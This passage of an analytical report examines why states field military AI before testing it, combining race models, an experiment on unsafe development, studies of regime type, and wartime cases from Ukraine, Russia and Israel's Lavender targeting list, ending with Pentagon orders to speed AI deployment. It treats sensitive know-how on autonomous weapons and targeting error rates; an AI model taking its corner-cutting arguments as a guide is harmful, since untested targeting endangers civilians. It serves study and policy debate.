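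Whether a lagging state deploys early depends on how far behind it is and on its enmity, meaning how bad it considers a rival's victory to be. A state far behind holds back because cutting corners would add danger without much chance of winning. States with far stronger rivals similarly invested less in precision munitions. A moderately hostile laggard also holds back unless it catches up. But a capable laggard facing a rival it hates deploys before it has learned to do so safely. If it then catches up, the shared risk falls because it can compete with a version it understands better.

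A simplified illustration, which leaves out learning and the rival's response, shows why the close laggard is the most tempted. Suppose a state values its own victory at 1 and its rival's at −*E*, where *E* is enmity. Shifting some probability from the rival's victory to its own is then worth 1 + *E* times that probability. The risky version adds Δ*p* to the state's chance of winning and Δ*r* to the chance of a disaster that costs it *D*. The state takes the risky version if

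Δ*p*(1 + *E*) > Δ*r* · *D*

With Δ*r* = 0.05 and *D* = 4, the gain must exceed 0.20.

| State | Δ*p* | Gain at *E* = 0 | Gain at *E* = 1 | Takes the risk at *E* = 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | No |
| Close laggard | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Distant laggard | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | No |

The values of Δ*p* are assumptions, based on the idea that the leader will probably win, and the distant laggard will probably lose, whichever version each uses. Without enmity even the close laggard holds back, but it takes the risk once *E* exceeds one-third. The leader does so only if *E* exceeds 3. The distant laggard would need an *E* above 9, so it would have to consider its rival's victory more than twice as bad as the disaster. Even a weak state that hates its rival must therefore also believe that the software could change the result before it will take the risk.

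Making a technology safer can lead states to use it in riskier ways, which economists call risk compensation. If Δ*r* is 0.08, the close laggard's gain of 0.30 falls short of the 0.32 it needs, so nobody deploys. If engineers cut Δ*r* to 0.05, the laggard deploys, and the added risk rises from zero to 5%. If they cut it to 0.01, the leader deploys too, but together the two states add only about 2%. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds this effect where competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies. The effect is a weaker objection to safety work on drones that armies already fly in combat.

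The model also assumes that a disaster hurts both states, but targeting errors mostly kill outsiders. The loss to the state that fielded the software, *D*, may therefore be far below 4. If *D* is 0.5, the gain needs to exceed only 0.025, and the leader takes the risk even without enmity. Being ahead or behind then matters much less, so leading powers also have a reason to cut testing. By the same reasoning, states should be slower to field untested AI for nuclear early warning, where one false alarm could destroy them, than for small drones or target lists.

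### What a state believes about its rival

States rarely know exactly how far ahead or behind they are. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models how this affects safety in a race between two states. Each state starts with a research capability *x* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance in the race is *x* − *s*. The winner deploys the technology, and a disaster follows with probability 1 − *s*.

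How much a performance lead helps a state win depends on decisiveness, *m*. A state with performance *k* beats a rival with performance *j* with probability *e*^(*mk*) / (*e*^(*mk*) + *e*^(*mj*)). A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1 and a 73% chance if *m* is 10. When decisiveness is low, a state gains little by cutting corners, so both states stay careful.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several rival countries still published their findings on fission. Once the American and British governments thought a bomb was achievable, spending grew until the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of American national income in 1944. The physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed this was improbable,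 and the project's scientists went ahead with the first test even though some of them still worried. But rivalry can't be the whole explanation. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who noted that the project kept taking unnecessary risks even after Germany was clearly going to lose.

In the model's extreme case, where the slightest lead wins and both states know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Enmity runs from 0 to 1, and at 1 a state considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster. With enmity at 0.9, a gap of 0.45 gives a safety level of 0.5 and a 50% chance of disaster, while a gap of 0.09 gives a 90% chance. These percentages illustrate how a close rival can push even the leader into cutting safety, but they are not forecasts.

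This partly conflicts with *Safety Not Guaranteed*, in which a close race can be safer than one with a capable laggard. The results differ because *Safety Not Guaranteed* lets states wait and learn, so a laggard that catches up has less reason to gamble, while in the other model each state chooses its safety level once. Peacetime competition, in which a ministry can put off a purchase for a year, is closer to the model with waiting, while a war in which every month of delay loses ground is closer to the single choice. In both models, states cut more corners when enmity is high, and a distant laggard holds back if it knows how far behind it is.

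A state that only suspects it is behind may behave very differently. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped to discourage the United States, but the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961, when Washington learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that fear of being behind drove this race. That may explain how the race began, but the American force passed 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of its growth came after the fear had proved false. The case also concerns how many missiles the United States built, and is little evidence of how well it tested them.

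Publishing capabilities would not always help. It lets rivals with very different capabilities see that competing is pointless, but it also lets closely matched rivals see that a small cut in safety might win. In the simulations, publicity is more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness is high. With one set of assumptions, the two are equally risky at an *m* of about 6. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms find it harder to keep a slow pace if they can hide their capabilities.

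Secrecy probably matters more for AI than for missiles, because satellite images can show how many launchers a state has but not how often its recognition software makes errors. Armies release videos of the strikes that succeed. An opponent that sees only these videos may wrongly conclude that its own carefully tested drones are inferior and that it is behind.

In the basic model only the winner deploys its system, but in a war both sides field their drones. Emery-Xu and colleagues make the model more useful for ordinary weapons by letting the loser's choices affect the chance of disaster too. Each state then bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness, so it invests less in safety. If both states contribute equally to the risk, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses only 55% of the safety it would choose in the basic model,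 unless the maximum applies.

In this model, the effect of enmity also depends on what is at stake. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect little corner-cutting over a new fighter or tank, even between bitter rivals, because losing that race changes a state's position only slightly. By this standard, a state at peace has only a weak reason to skip tests for most military AI. The reason is stronger in war, when a small improvement in drones may decide whether a town falls that month.

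Competition among companies can have a similar effect inside one country. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarizes the result: splitting the same resources among more firms moves effort from safety to speed. The parallel with arms makers is loose, but a defence ministry that has a dozen drone companies compete for the same few engineers might get products sooner, with less testing.

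### An experiment with 338 players

The models assume that competitors calculate their interests correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports how people behaved in such a race. The experiment paired participants online, and each acted as a company. In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, each additional round had a 20% chance of ending the race. The player who had gone further won a prize, and tied players shared it.

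Choosing Unsafe also raised a player's risk of losing everything earned in the game, but only players who won or tied faced this risk. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner who chose Unsafe in every round faced the maximum, and one who chose it in half the rounds faced half of that.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not fit them to the results. They expected players to act more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and expected each player's general attitude to risk, measured separately, to predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither hypothesis, and players behaved almost identically at 60% and 90%.

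The finding about falling behind comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, which looked for patterns not predicted in advance. Four of the main regressions estimate how race position relates to a player's choice. Only one shows a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, just under the 5% threshold (*p* = 0.048), and it applies to rounds after both players chose Safe. In those rounds, being one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. In the two simplest of the four regressions, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, although neither estimate is significant. Chance could easily produce this mixture of results.

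The opponent's last move was a better predictor. In all four regressions, players had significantly higher odds of choosing Unsafe, roughly double, after the opponent had done so. In a separate analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance, the same effect narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.057). They caution that each choice depends on everything earlier in the game, so the regressions can't isolate its cause.

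The experiment therefore gives only weak support to the idea that laggards cut corners, and somewhat better support to the idea that rivals copy each other's carelessness. If the second effect carries over to armies, a state that fielded an untested drone would make its enemy more likely to do the same, whichever of them was ahead. But it is a large step to armies from a game in which strangers played the role of companies for small sums. The game also punished only the player who took the risk, so it does not test what happens when a disaster harms every competitor, as in the race models.

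### Leaders who are losing a war

A race model treats a state as a single decision-maker, but the person who approves a weapon may have different interests from the country. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke 1994) models a leader who knows more about a foreign conflict than the citizens who can remove him. The citizens cannot tell whether a decision was wise when he made it, so they judge him by the outcome. The threat of removal discourages reckless wars. But when a war is going badly, the same threat gives the leader a reason to "gamble for resurrection" by continuing a war that well-informed citizens would end, since stopping would cost him his office.

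Their argument is about whether to keep fighting, but it can be extended to weapons. Suppose a losing leader can wait for a tested drone or field an untested one now. If he waits, the country will lose ten towns. The untested drone has a 20% chance of saving them all and an 80% chance of failing so badly that the country loses twenty. Fielding it would lose sixteen towns on average, so the country is better off waiting. But if losing any towns would end the leader's career, he can stay in office only by fielding the untested drone, which gives him a 20% chance.

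A country can also have a sound reason to make the same choice. If the ten towns include the capital and losing them would end the country's independence, losing twenty is hardly worse, and the gamble is right for citizens as well as for the leader. Early fielding in a desperate war is therefore poor evidence that a leader is protecting himself. The response to the first failures is better evidence, because an army fighting for the country's survival needs to find out quickly whether the drone works, while a leader fighting to keep his office has reason to hide that it doesn't.

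The temptation to field an untested system also varies among leaders. *Peace at What Price?* argues that leaders are much more likely to be punished at home for failing to win if the public can credibly link them to the decision to fight. Debs and Goemans argue in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* that leaders concede more readily when losing office has milder consequences. If both are right, the temptation should be strongest for a leader who started the war and expects prison or death after a defeat, and weakest for a newly elected leader who inherited the war. Neither work studies weapons testing, so applying them to untested AI is an inference.

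### Autocracies and democracies

Autocrats may value autonomous weapons because they fear their own soldiers. Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016) points out that such a weapon will not ask for a raise or withdraw its support. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* adds that machines could obey a single person, and expects competition to rush their adoption despite caution in the armed forces. Both sources discuss motive and give no data on what autocrats have bought.

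Fear of a coup doesn't always lead a ruler to favour untested systems. He has good reason to worry about a weapon that might misidentify his own guards, or that a disloyal engineer could alter. He would depend on a few technicians instead of many soldiers. Errors matter less to him when he uses the weapon to frighten protesters, because a machine that sometimes strikes the wrong person may frighten them just as well. If fear of a coup leads to careless fielding, it will probably do so first in internal security.

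Autocracies may also be worse at learning that a system fails. A contribution to the online forum ISSF sets out the argument that officers in democracies owe their promotions more to merit than to political loyalty and can tell civilian leaders bad news with less fear of punishment. *Rulers and Generals* models autocrats who cannot credibly promise a dismissed general a comfortable retirement, partly because they fear that he might join a coup. In some outcomes of the model, generals who expect severe punishment ignore what they know about the war when they choose their tactics. A colonel whose drones keep hitting the wrong trucks could face similar pressure to report success. Such a state may have test ranges and skilled testers but little capacity to test, because that capacity includes acting on the results.

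Democracies have a milder version of the same problem. American junior officers who knew the Shadow drone was failing risked their promotions but not their lives. The press and the legislature can find such failures, although secrecy about targeting software makes this harder.

Voters' dislike of military deaths gives democratic governments another reason to want uncrewed weapons. Sauer and Schörnig (2012), in *Killer Drones*, argue that the interests and norms that supposedly make democracies peaceful also make these systems especially appealing to them, and that relying on such systems may make democracies more prone to war. Horowitz, in Penn Today's *Penn Researcher Illustrates Impact of Drone Usage in Areas of Conflict*, says that drones remove the danger to pilots, which makes some states, particularly democracies, more likely to strike suspected militants. States other than democracies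 also want to protect their soldiers. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) finds that major military powers, in their official statements and announced projects, aim to take soldiers out of direct combat to reduce casualties and fight more effectively.

Concern for soldiers could either speed up fielding or slow it down. A government that wants to avoid losing soldiers has a reason to test any system that flies near its troops. The same government may hurry a system that replaces troops, because testing keeps soldiers in danger longer, and most of the people an untested system might kill cannot vote in its elections. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, citing research that democracies take care to avoid casualties. In their model, a democracy still chooses less safety against an autocracy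 than against another democracy, because it responds to its rival's corner-cutting. This result depends on the assumed difference between democracies and autocracies, which they did not measure.

The best data on regime type concern armed drones, not AI. *Droning On* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz 2017) found that both democracies and autocracies were more likely to develop armed drone programmes than mixed regimes, which combine features of each. Security threats made states more likely to seek drones, but technological capacity strongly predicted which states obtained the most sophisticated ones. *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann 2022) covered a longer period, from 1994 to 2019, and found that regime type had no significant effect until 2010. From 2011, non-democracies became significantly more likely to pursue and obtain armed drones. Horowitz and colleagues attribute the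 change to China's entry into the export market, which made it easier for non-democracies in particular to obtain them. A forecast made in 2010 from the motives of autocrats would have missed this change in supply.

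## What Ukraine, Russia and Israel have fielded in wartime

Ukraine, Russia and Israel have all used AI in combat in the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, and outsiders have learned something about the results from wreckage, videos, documents and interviews with soldiers. None of the three publishes full test results, so nearly every error rate comes from the software's developers, its users or their enemies.

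### Ukraine: pilots as testers

Russia has many more soldiers than Ukraine, and Ukrainian officials told CSIS that they want machines to take over as much of the fighting as possible. Most of the AI Ukraine has fielded steers a drone after a pilot has chosen its target. One of the most widely used systems is the VGI-9, a guidance kit for small attack drones. If interference builds up on the way, the pilot switches on a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has crossed the jammed area. Valuable Russian vehicles often have jammers that cover the last 200 to 300 metres of the drone's approach, so the pilot locks the software onto the vehicle from farther away and the drone flies the rest of the route alone.

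In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) concluded that neither Ukraine nor Russia was using AI drones at scale. That soon changed in Ukraine. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, reports that AI guidance spread first to small quadcopters during 2025 and then, from spring 2026, to "middle-strike" drones, fixed-wing aircraft that attack supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front. In early 2025 the long-range Lyutyi drone, which reportedly accounted for up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, still made its final approach mainly under manual control. By June 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry was describing long-range drones that switch to autonomous control for the final approach, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike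 system* (2026).

Ukrainian sources agree that guidance helps, but their estimates of how often pilots hit their targets without it differ widely. An official cited in GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* gave Reuters a much higher hit rate than most front-line operators gave CSIS.

| Kind of drone | Share of strikes that succeed | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Small and cheap, flown by hand | 10–15% | Front-line operators, to CSIS |
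| Flown by hand by highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | Front-line operators, to CSIS |
| Flown by hand, in general | 30–50% | A Ukrainian official, cited by GZERO Media |
| With autonomous navigation | 70–80% | CSIS, from interviews with officials and manufacturers |

CSIS concludes that guidance makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed, so one or two drones can do the work of eight or nine. If the official's baseline is right, guidance makes success only 1.4 to 2.7 times as likely. Some of that smaller gain may not come from the software either, because units did not assign guided and unguided drones to missions at random. They may have given the guided ones to better crews or sent them after easier targets.

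But one manufacturer of these drones, quoted by the Institute for the Study of War, said in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw" after almost two years of testing. The drones had trouble following moving targets, and their cameras could not recognise anything 500 metres away. Two months earlier, CSIS had put the average recognition range in combat at one kilometre. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* also reported that the drones could not yet hit moving trucks. The convoy attacks of 2026 suggest that either the software or its users have improved a good deal since then.

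Ukraine uses test ranges for some systems. In 2024 the American company Shield AI flew its V-BAT reconnaissance drone at one while seven powerful jammers were running. Ukrainian forces then launched it about 40 kilometres behind the front and flew it another 95 kilometres into contested territory, where it located an air-defence battery for a rocket strike. Other systems have gone to the front sooner. In May 2025 a Ukrainian start-up announced that the GOGOL-M, a mother ship that carries two small attack drones, had flown its first autonomous missions, which the company described as a trial against Russian targets. The Institute for the Study of War said the system's effectiveness was unclear.

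Company figures describe how well a drone flies to a target better than how well it recognises one. ZIR, another Ukrainian guidance kit, lands within about 90 centimetres of its aim point and can follow vehicles at up to 64 kilometres an hour, according to CSIS. Its developers trained it on open-source data to recognise infantry, tanks and artillery, as well as civilian cars and minivans. The published figures don't cover how often it confuses military and civilian vans, which a buyer would need to know. The pilot chooses the target and is supposed to catch such mistakes, but may have only a poor picture. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* quotes a Ukrainian pilot who had recently hit what appeared to be a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away and said he could never have reached it without the software.

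Guiding a drone to another drone is easier, because few other things in the sky look like the target. Ukraine began deploying human-piloted interceptor drones in August 2025. Since November, interceptors have made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones (Varenikova 2026, New York Times). The number of attempts would be more useful than the number of successes for judging reliability, but an interceptor that misses usually does less harm than an attack drone that targets the wrong vehicle.

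Several years of US procurement had certified Skydio's X2 reconnaissance drone for a different enemy, so it was effectively untested for the war in Ukraine. Skydio had designed it to meet US military requirements from the early 2010s, when planners had places such as Iraq and Afghanistan in mind and expected little jamming. The X2's radio used fixed frequencies, which Russian jammers could easily block, and the drone lost contact with its pilots. Skydio's team told CSIS that it had warned of this weakness. The company, which has shipped about 1,000 drones to Ukraine, then made more than 30 visits there between 2022 and 2024 and used what it learned to build the X10D, which resists jamming and can navigate without satellites.

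### Russia: autonomous drones with foreign chips

Russia began using machine vision on its Lancet loitering munition in 2023. In a video published in January 2024, a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and struck a pile of debris. One video can't establish a failure rate, but the Institute for the Study of War also mentions reports of other faults in the lock-on mode that winter. Russia responded partly by building drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot block. In January 2026 it began fitting Starlink satellite terminals to drones at scale, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. Jamming therefore doesn't force an army to hand the final choice to software, and Russia has repeatedly looked for ways to keep a human pilot connected.

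Russia has also fielded drones that need no pilot in the final stage of an attack. Ukrainian military intelligence says that the V2U, a loitering munition, can search for and select its own targets. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that the drone carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin computing module on a Chinese circuit board. The Institute for the Study of War describes what seems to be the same drone, which Russia was launching 30 to 50 times a day in test groups of two to six, without an operator having to approve the strike.

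With 900 to 1,500 launches a month, Russia could soon measure even a low error rate, but only if it knew what each drone hit. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), a machine-written summary of press reports, says that the V2U works without a communication channel. If so, the drone sends back no pictures of its last seconds, and Russian engineers must rely on other drones or on whatever Ukrainians publish to learn what it hit.

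The same summary says that V2Us have attacked groups of people, including at markets, but doesn't establish whether the software made a mistake or its users sent it there. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* describes recognising armoured vehicles and howitzers as very achievable, and a market crowd looks like neither. If the reports are accurate, the developers may have trained the software to attack people, in which case it probably cannot tell soldiers from civilians. The Molniya strike in Zaporizhzhia raises the same question about which targets Russian developers choose. In both cases most of the evidence comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in portraying Russian weapons as indiscriminate.

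Western export controls have not kept the necessary chips out of Russia. A Ukrainian military official says that the MS001, a version of the Shahed, also carries a Jetson Orin. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware (*Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*) that it sells these modules to students, developers and start-ups, that they are not available in Russia, and that it will cut off any distributor that breaks the rules. Dependence on such modules could improve reliability, because Russian developers can test on the same cheap hardware that will fly. It could also reduce reliability, because a sudden loss of supply would force them to move the software to another chip and test it again.

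The best independent figures cover all Shahed-type drones, with or without AI. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, between 11.5% and 18.7% of those launched hit something in each month from April to December 2025. The rate fell to 5% on some days with large, deep attacks and reached 40% to 50% on days with 100 to 200 drones. Variation this large would hide any effect of better or worse recognition software. A drone counted as a hit also may not have struck its intended target.

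Russia has money for drones, and its government reportedly invested 243 billion roubles (about $3 billion) in 407 aircraft companies in 2023 and 2024. Volunteer groups had pioneered much of its drone work, but the Kremlin has been bringing them under central control and keeping some away from the front. A state-backed centre at the base of one volunteer battalion reportedly produced cheap drones that Ukrainian jamming easily defeated. Developers who cannot visit the units that use their products will learn little from combat.

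### Israel: a list of 37,000 people

Israel's best-known systems help intelligence officers choose targets. The Gospel, or Habsora, proposes buildings and other sites to strike. Lavender scores people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learns from data on known members and looks for the same traits in others, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a militant or often changing phones. Officers choose the score above which a person becomes a possible target.

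+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said the software marked as many as 37,000 people early in the Gaza war. They said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and that the army then approved sweeping use of the list. Fortune (2024) could not verify these accounts, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that nobody can fully verify them without access to the systems.

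The sample was large enough to be informative. If it contained 300 people, the 95% range for the true figure is about 86% to 93%. A 10% error rate across all 37,000 people would mean that 3,700 had no such affiliation, though the army did not strike everyone on the list. A larger problem is that analysts had no independent record of who belonged to Hamas, so they were comparing one intelligence judgement with another. A source who worked with the data scientists said that the training data included staff of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry and that the team had used "Hamas operative" loosely enough to include civil defence workers. Software trained that way would tend to mark more civilians, and a checker who used the same loose definition would count them as correct.

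The result also applied to only one cut-off score. A senior officer said the army attacked people with lower scores on days when it had too few targets. To illustrate with invented accuracy figures, suppose the original cut-off marked 20,000 people with 90% accuracy, and a lower one added 17,000 with 70% accuracy. The list would contain 7,100 errors, almost twice as many as the sample implied, and overall accuracy would fall to 81%. The officer's account suggests that the added people included police and civil defence workers.

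Finding the person added further errors. The officer said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) describes a strike on a money changer in November 2023, seven hours after officers had last checked where he was. He had left, and the strike killed two women. If a system identifies the right person nine times in ten and finds him nine times in ten, both steps succeed 81% of the time.

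### Twenty seconds of review

Officers told +972 Magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds on each low-ranking target, checking only that it was a man. That check could catch a woman the software had marked by mistake, but not a man. A Washington Post investigation, reprinted by the NZ Herald in December 2024, found that vetting took from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, the army required two pieces of human intelligence to support a Lavender prediction. It reduced this to one when the war began, and a soldier said that some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division used none. Kingsley also found that the amount of checking varied from unit to unit, which may explain the different times.

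Lack of staff only partly explains the short checks. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers ran the target centre around the clock. If each worked an eight-hour shift, together they could have given every one of the 37,000 people an hour's review in about 15 days. At 20 seconds per person, they could have finished the whole list in less than an hour. The soldiers had other work, and an hour may be too short for a hard case, but the army could have checked far more thoroughly than the officers describe.

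The military rejects this account. In The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it says that Lavender is "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources, that it uses no AI to identify terrorists, and that analysts must examine every target independently. It told the Post that its tools had reduced harm to civilians and made human work more accurate. The denial about AI is hard to reconcile with footage, obtained by +972 Magazine, of a 2023 lecture in which the head of the army's data science and AI centre described ranking people by their likeness to known militants and setting a threshold. Both accounts of independent examination could be accurate, because the military describes its rules and the officers describe what units did.

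### Accepting errors and failing to measure them

Israel was able to test its military AI. Its signals intelligence unit had worked on data science for years, Lavender dated from 2020, and by October 2023 about 60% of the unit's staff held engineering or technical jobs. An internal audit had found one Arabic-language tool less accurate than a human officer. But senior commanders received reports that did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person, so they could not apply such warnings to particular targets.

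Khlaaf and Myers West distinguish risk tolerance, the amount of risk people will accept, from a risk threshold, the level above which someone must act. According to the officers, the army tolerated a 10% error rate for low-ranking targets because it considered its analysts' time too valuable to spend on them. There is no sign in these accounts of a threshold that would have stopped the strikes if errors rose. One officer defended the choice by saying he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He could be right, but he gave no error rate for human analysts.

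The army knew much less about how accurately it predicted civilian deaths. Officers often used a model that divided Gaza into 620 sectors and estimated from phone signals how many residents had left each one. They assumed that a given building had emptied at the same rate as its sector. In November 2023 Israel struck a house in a largely deserted part of Gaza City. The model would have given an estimate of only a handful of people inside, but 52 members of one extended family were sheltering there. Survivors counted at least 42 dead.

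Kingsley interviewed 11 officers who said that reviews after strikes rarely tried to count the civilian dead, which made it almost impossible to assess the model that predicted civilian deaths. American special operations officers warned their Israeli counterparts that the model's estimates were badly wrong, and Israeli air force analysts urged more drone surveillance. The Israeli military told Kingsley that its methods followed the law and that a panel was examining hundreds of strikes. Israel apparently had an error rate for identifying militants and accepted it, but it mostly did not check how often its predictions of civilian deaths were wrong, although it had the means to do so.

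Israel has since expanded its use of AI. Ynet's *The first AI war?* reports that a new division, Bina, which combines most of the military's AI units, operated for the first time in the 2026 war with Iran. The general who oversees it says the goal is to "turn one tank into 100 tanks". An increase of that kind would also multiply the amount of checking needed.

### What armies learn from combat

Combat quickly shows whether a drone can fly and hit a target, but units often never learn that a drone chose the wrong one. Suppose a unit makes 1,000 strikes and 50 hit the wrong kind of object. If the unit learns of one error in ten, it records five and estimates its error rate at 0.5% instead of 5%. More strikes would not correct the estimate, because the number of unreported errors would grow in proportion. The bias is probably worst for the most autonomous drones, which may have no link to an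 operator, and for strikes far behind the front, where no friendly soldier can inspect the result.

After a strike kills a man whom software listed as a militant, that listing may be the only evidence of who he was. If the army then counts him as a militant, the software will appear to have been right. Outside scrutiny can expose such errors, but few cases receive it. The only two officers Israel is known to have dismissed over the air campaign had overseen a strike on foreign aid workers, whose identities were easy to establish.

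Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that the battlefield has become a testing ground and that this is unlawful in principle. Commanders must anticipate an attack's effects, so withdrawing a faulty system afterwards is not enough. The briefing concerns decision-support software, and there the objection is strong, since people wrongly listed as targets had no part in the fighting. It is weaker for a guided drone used against a trench in an area civilians left years ago, where a miss does little harm and delay gets defenders killed. Attacks on convoys 150 miles to the rear are an intermediate case, because civilians use the same roads. Human Rights Watch adds that data from one war may be a poor test for another, as happened with the X2 when it was used outside the conditions its designers had assumed.

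### Weakness, war or opportunity

Ukraine only partly fits the claim that weaker states hurry. Its shortage of soldiers gave it a strong reason to want autonomous weapons, but the Institute for the Study of War found that shortages of investment, computing power and AI specialists were slowing its work on them. Weakness pushed Ukraine towards cheap guidance while making fuller autonomy harder to build. Russia has more men and money, yet observers reported it launching drones daily without operator approval before they reported Ukraine doing so. Russia was behind Ukraine in systems for collecting and sharing battlefield data, which may have added to the pressure to hurry.

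Israel does not fit the claim if weakness means being poorer or less advanced than the enemy, because it was far stronger than Hamas in every technology discussed here. But an attack had just killed about 1,200 people, and a senior officer told Kingsley that the leadership believed the country faced an existential threat. The air force then used up much of its list of vetted targets within days, and officers came under intense pressure to find more.

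Opportunity mattered too, since Israel could not have marked 37,000 people without years of surveillance and software already in place. It had also used target-finding software in an 11-day war in 2021, when it struck 450 targets. The biggest changes in October 2023 were in how much checking the army required and how many civilian deaths it allowed. It began tightening the limits on civilian deaths that November, while the war continued, so war alone does not determine a state's standards. Fear, the supply of bombs and pressure from abroad also affect them.

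Comparing Ukraine and Israel before and after they were attacked is more informative than comparing them with each other and Russia, because all three were at war and cannot show what a state at peace would have done. Ukraine shortened its approvals after the invasion, and Israel relaxed its checks after the Hamas attack. Neither had suddenly lost its engineers or other talent, but both had come to believe that they had no time. Evidence of similar haste in a state without a war on its own territory would weaken the explanation that a perceived lack of time caused these changes, and strengthen the case that rivalry, or just having the software available, is enough.

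## How much the United States and China test before fielding

The United States has more money, test ranges and engineers than any other military power, and in early 2026 no enemy was attacking its territory. If it still cut testing, poverty and invasion cannot fully explain why states field military AI carelessly. On 9 January 2026, seven weeks before the war with Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials in a strategy memorandum to approach questions of risk "as if we were at war".

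### Orders to hurry

In that memorandum, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, describes military AI as a race that the United States is already leading. It wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute. This power seems to cover Directive 3000.09, which requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, because the directive is the department's own policy. The memorandum does not require the board to publish its waivers.

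Hegseth also ordered officials to eliminate "blockers" to a list that includes testing and certification. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", and the word "other" implies that testing is one of those policies. Without that ending, the order could mean making tests easier to run.

In the best-known sentence, Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means that a model pursues the goals its developers or users intend. Hegseth does not define the word, and may have meant only that a model will sometimes refuse or misread a request. He estimates neither risk, and nobody can estimate the second for a model whose failure rate is unknown.

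Officials must report every month on how fast they deploy AI, and future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and on its effect on missions. The memorandum does not require an error rate. The Royal Navy made a similar choice before Jutland, when it rewarded gunners for speed. The strategy does fund better simulation and calls for feedback from users within days, which could expose many faults if units report failures as readily as successes.

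Thirty days may be enough to test a model for office work. To rule out an error rate above 1% in each of 20 staff tasks, testers would need 300 answers per task with no errors, or 6,000 in total. At ten minutes an answer, ten checkers would finish in 13 working days. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, a commentary by Kane and Chaudhry (2026), reports that eight companies may now supply models for the Pentagon's most secret networks, up from one before May. If each released a model every three months, checking them would take about 18 people working full time, which the Pentagon could easily afford. Testing a model's part in choosing targets takes much longer, because the checkers must find out what was on the ground.

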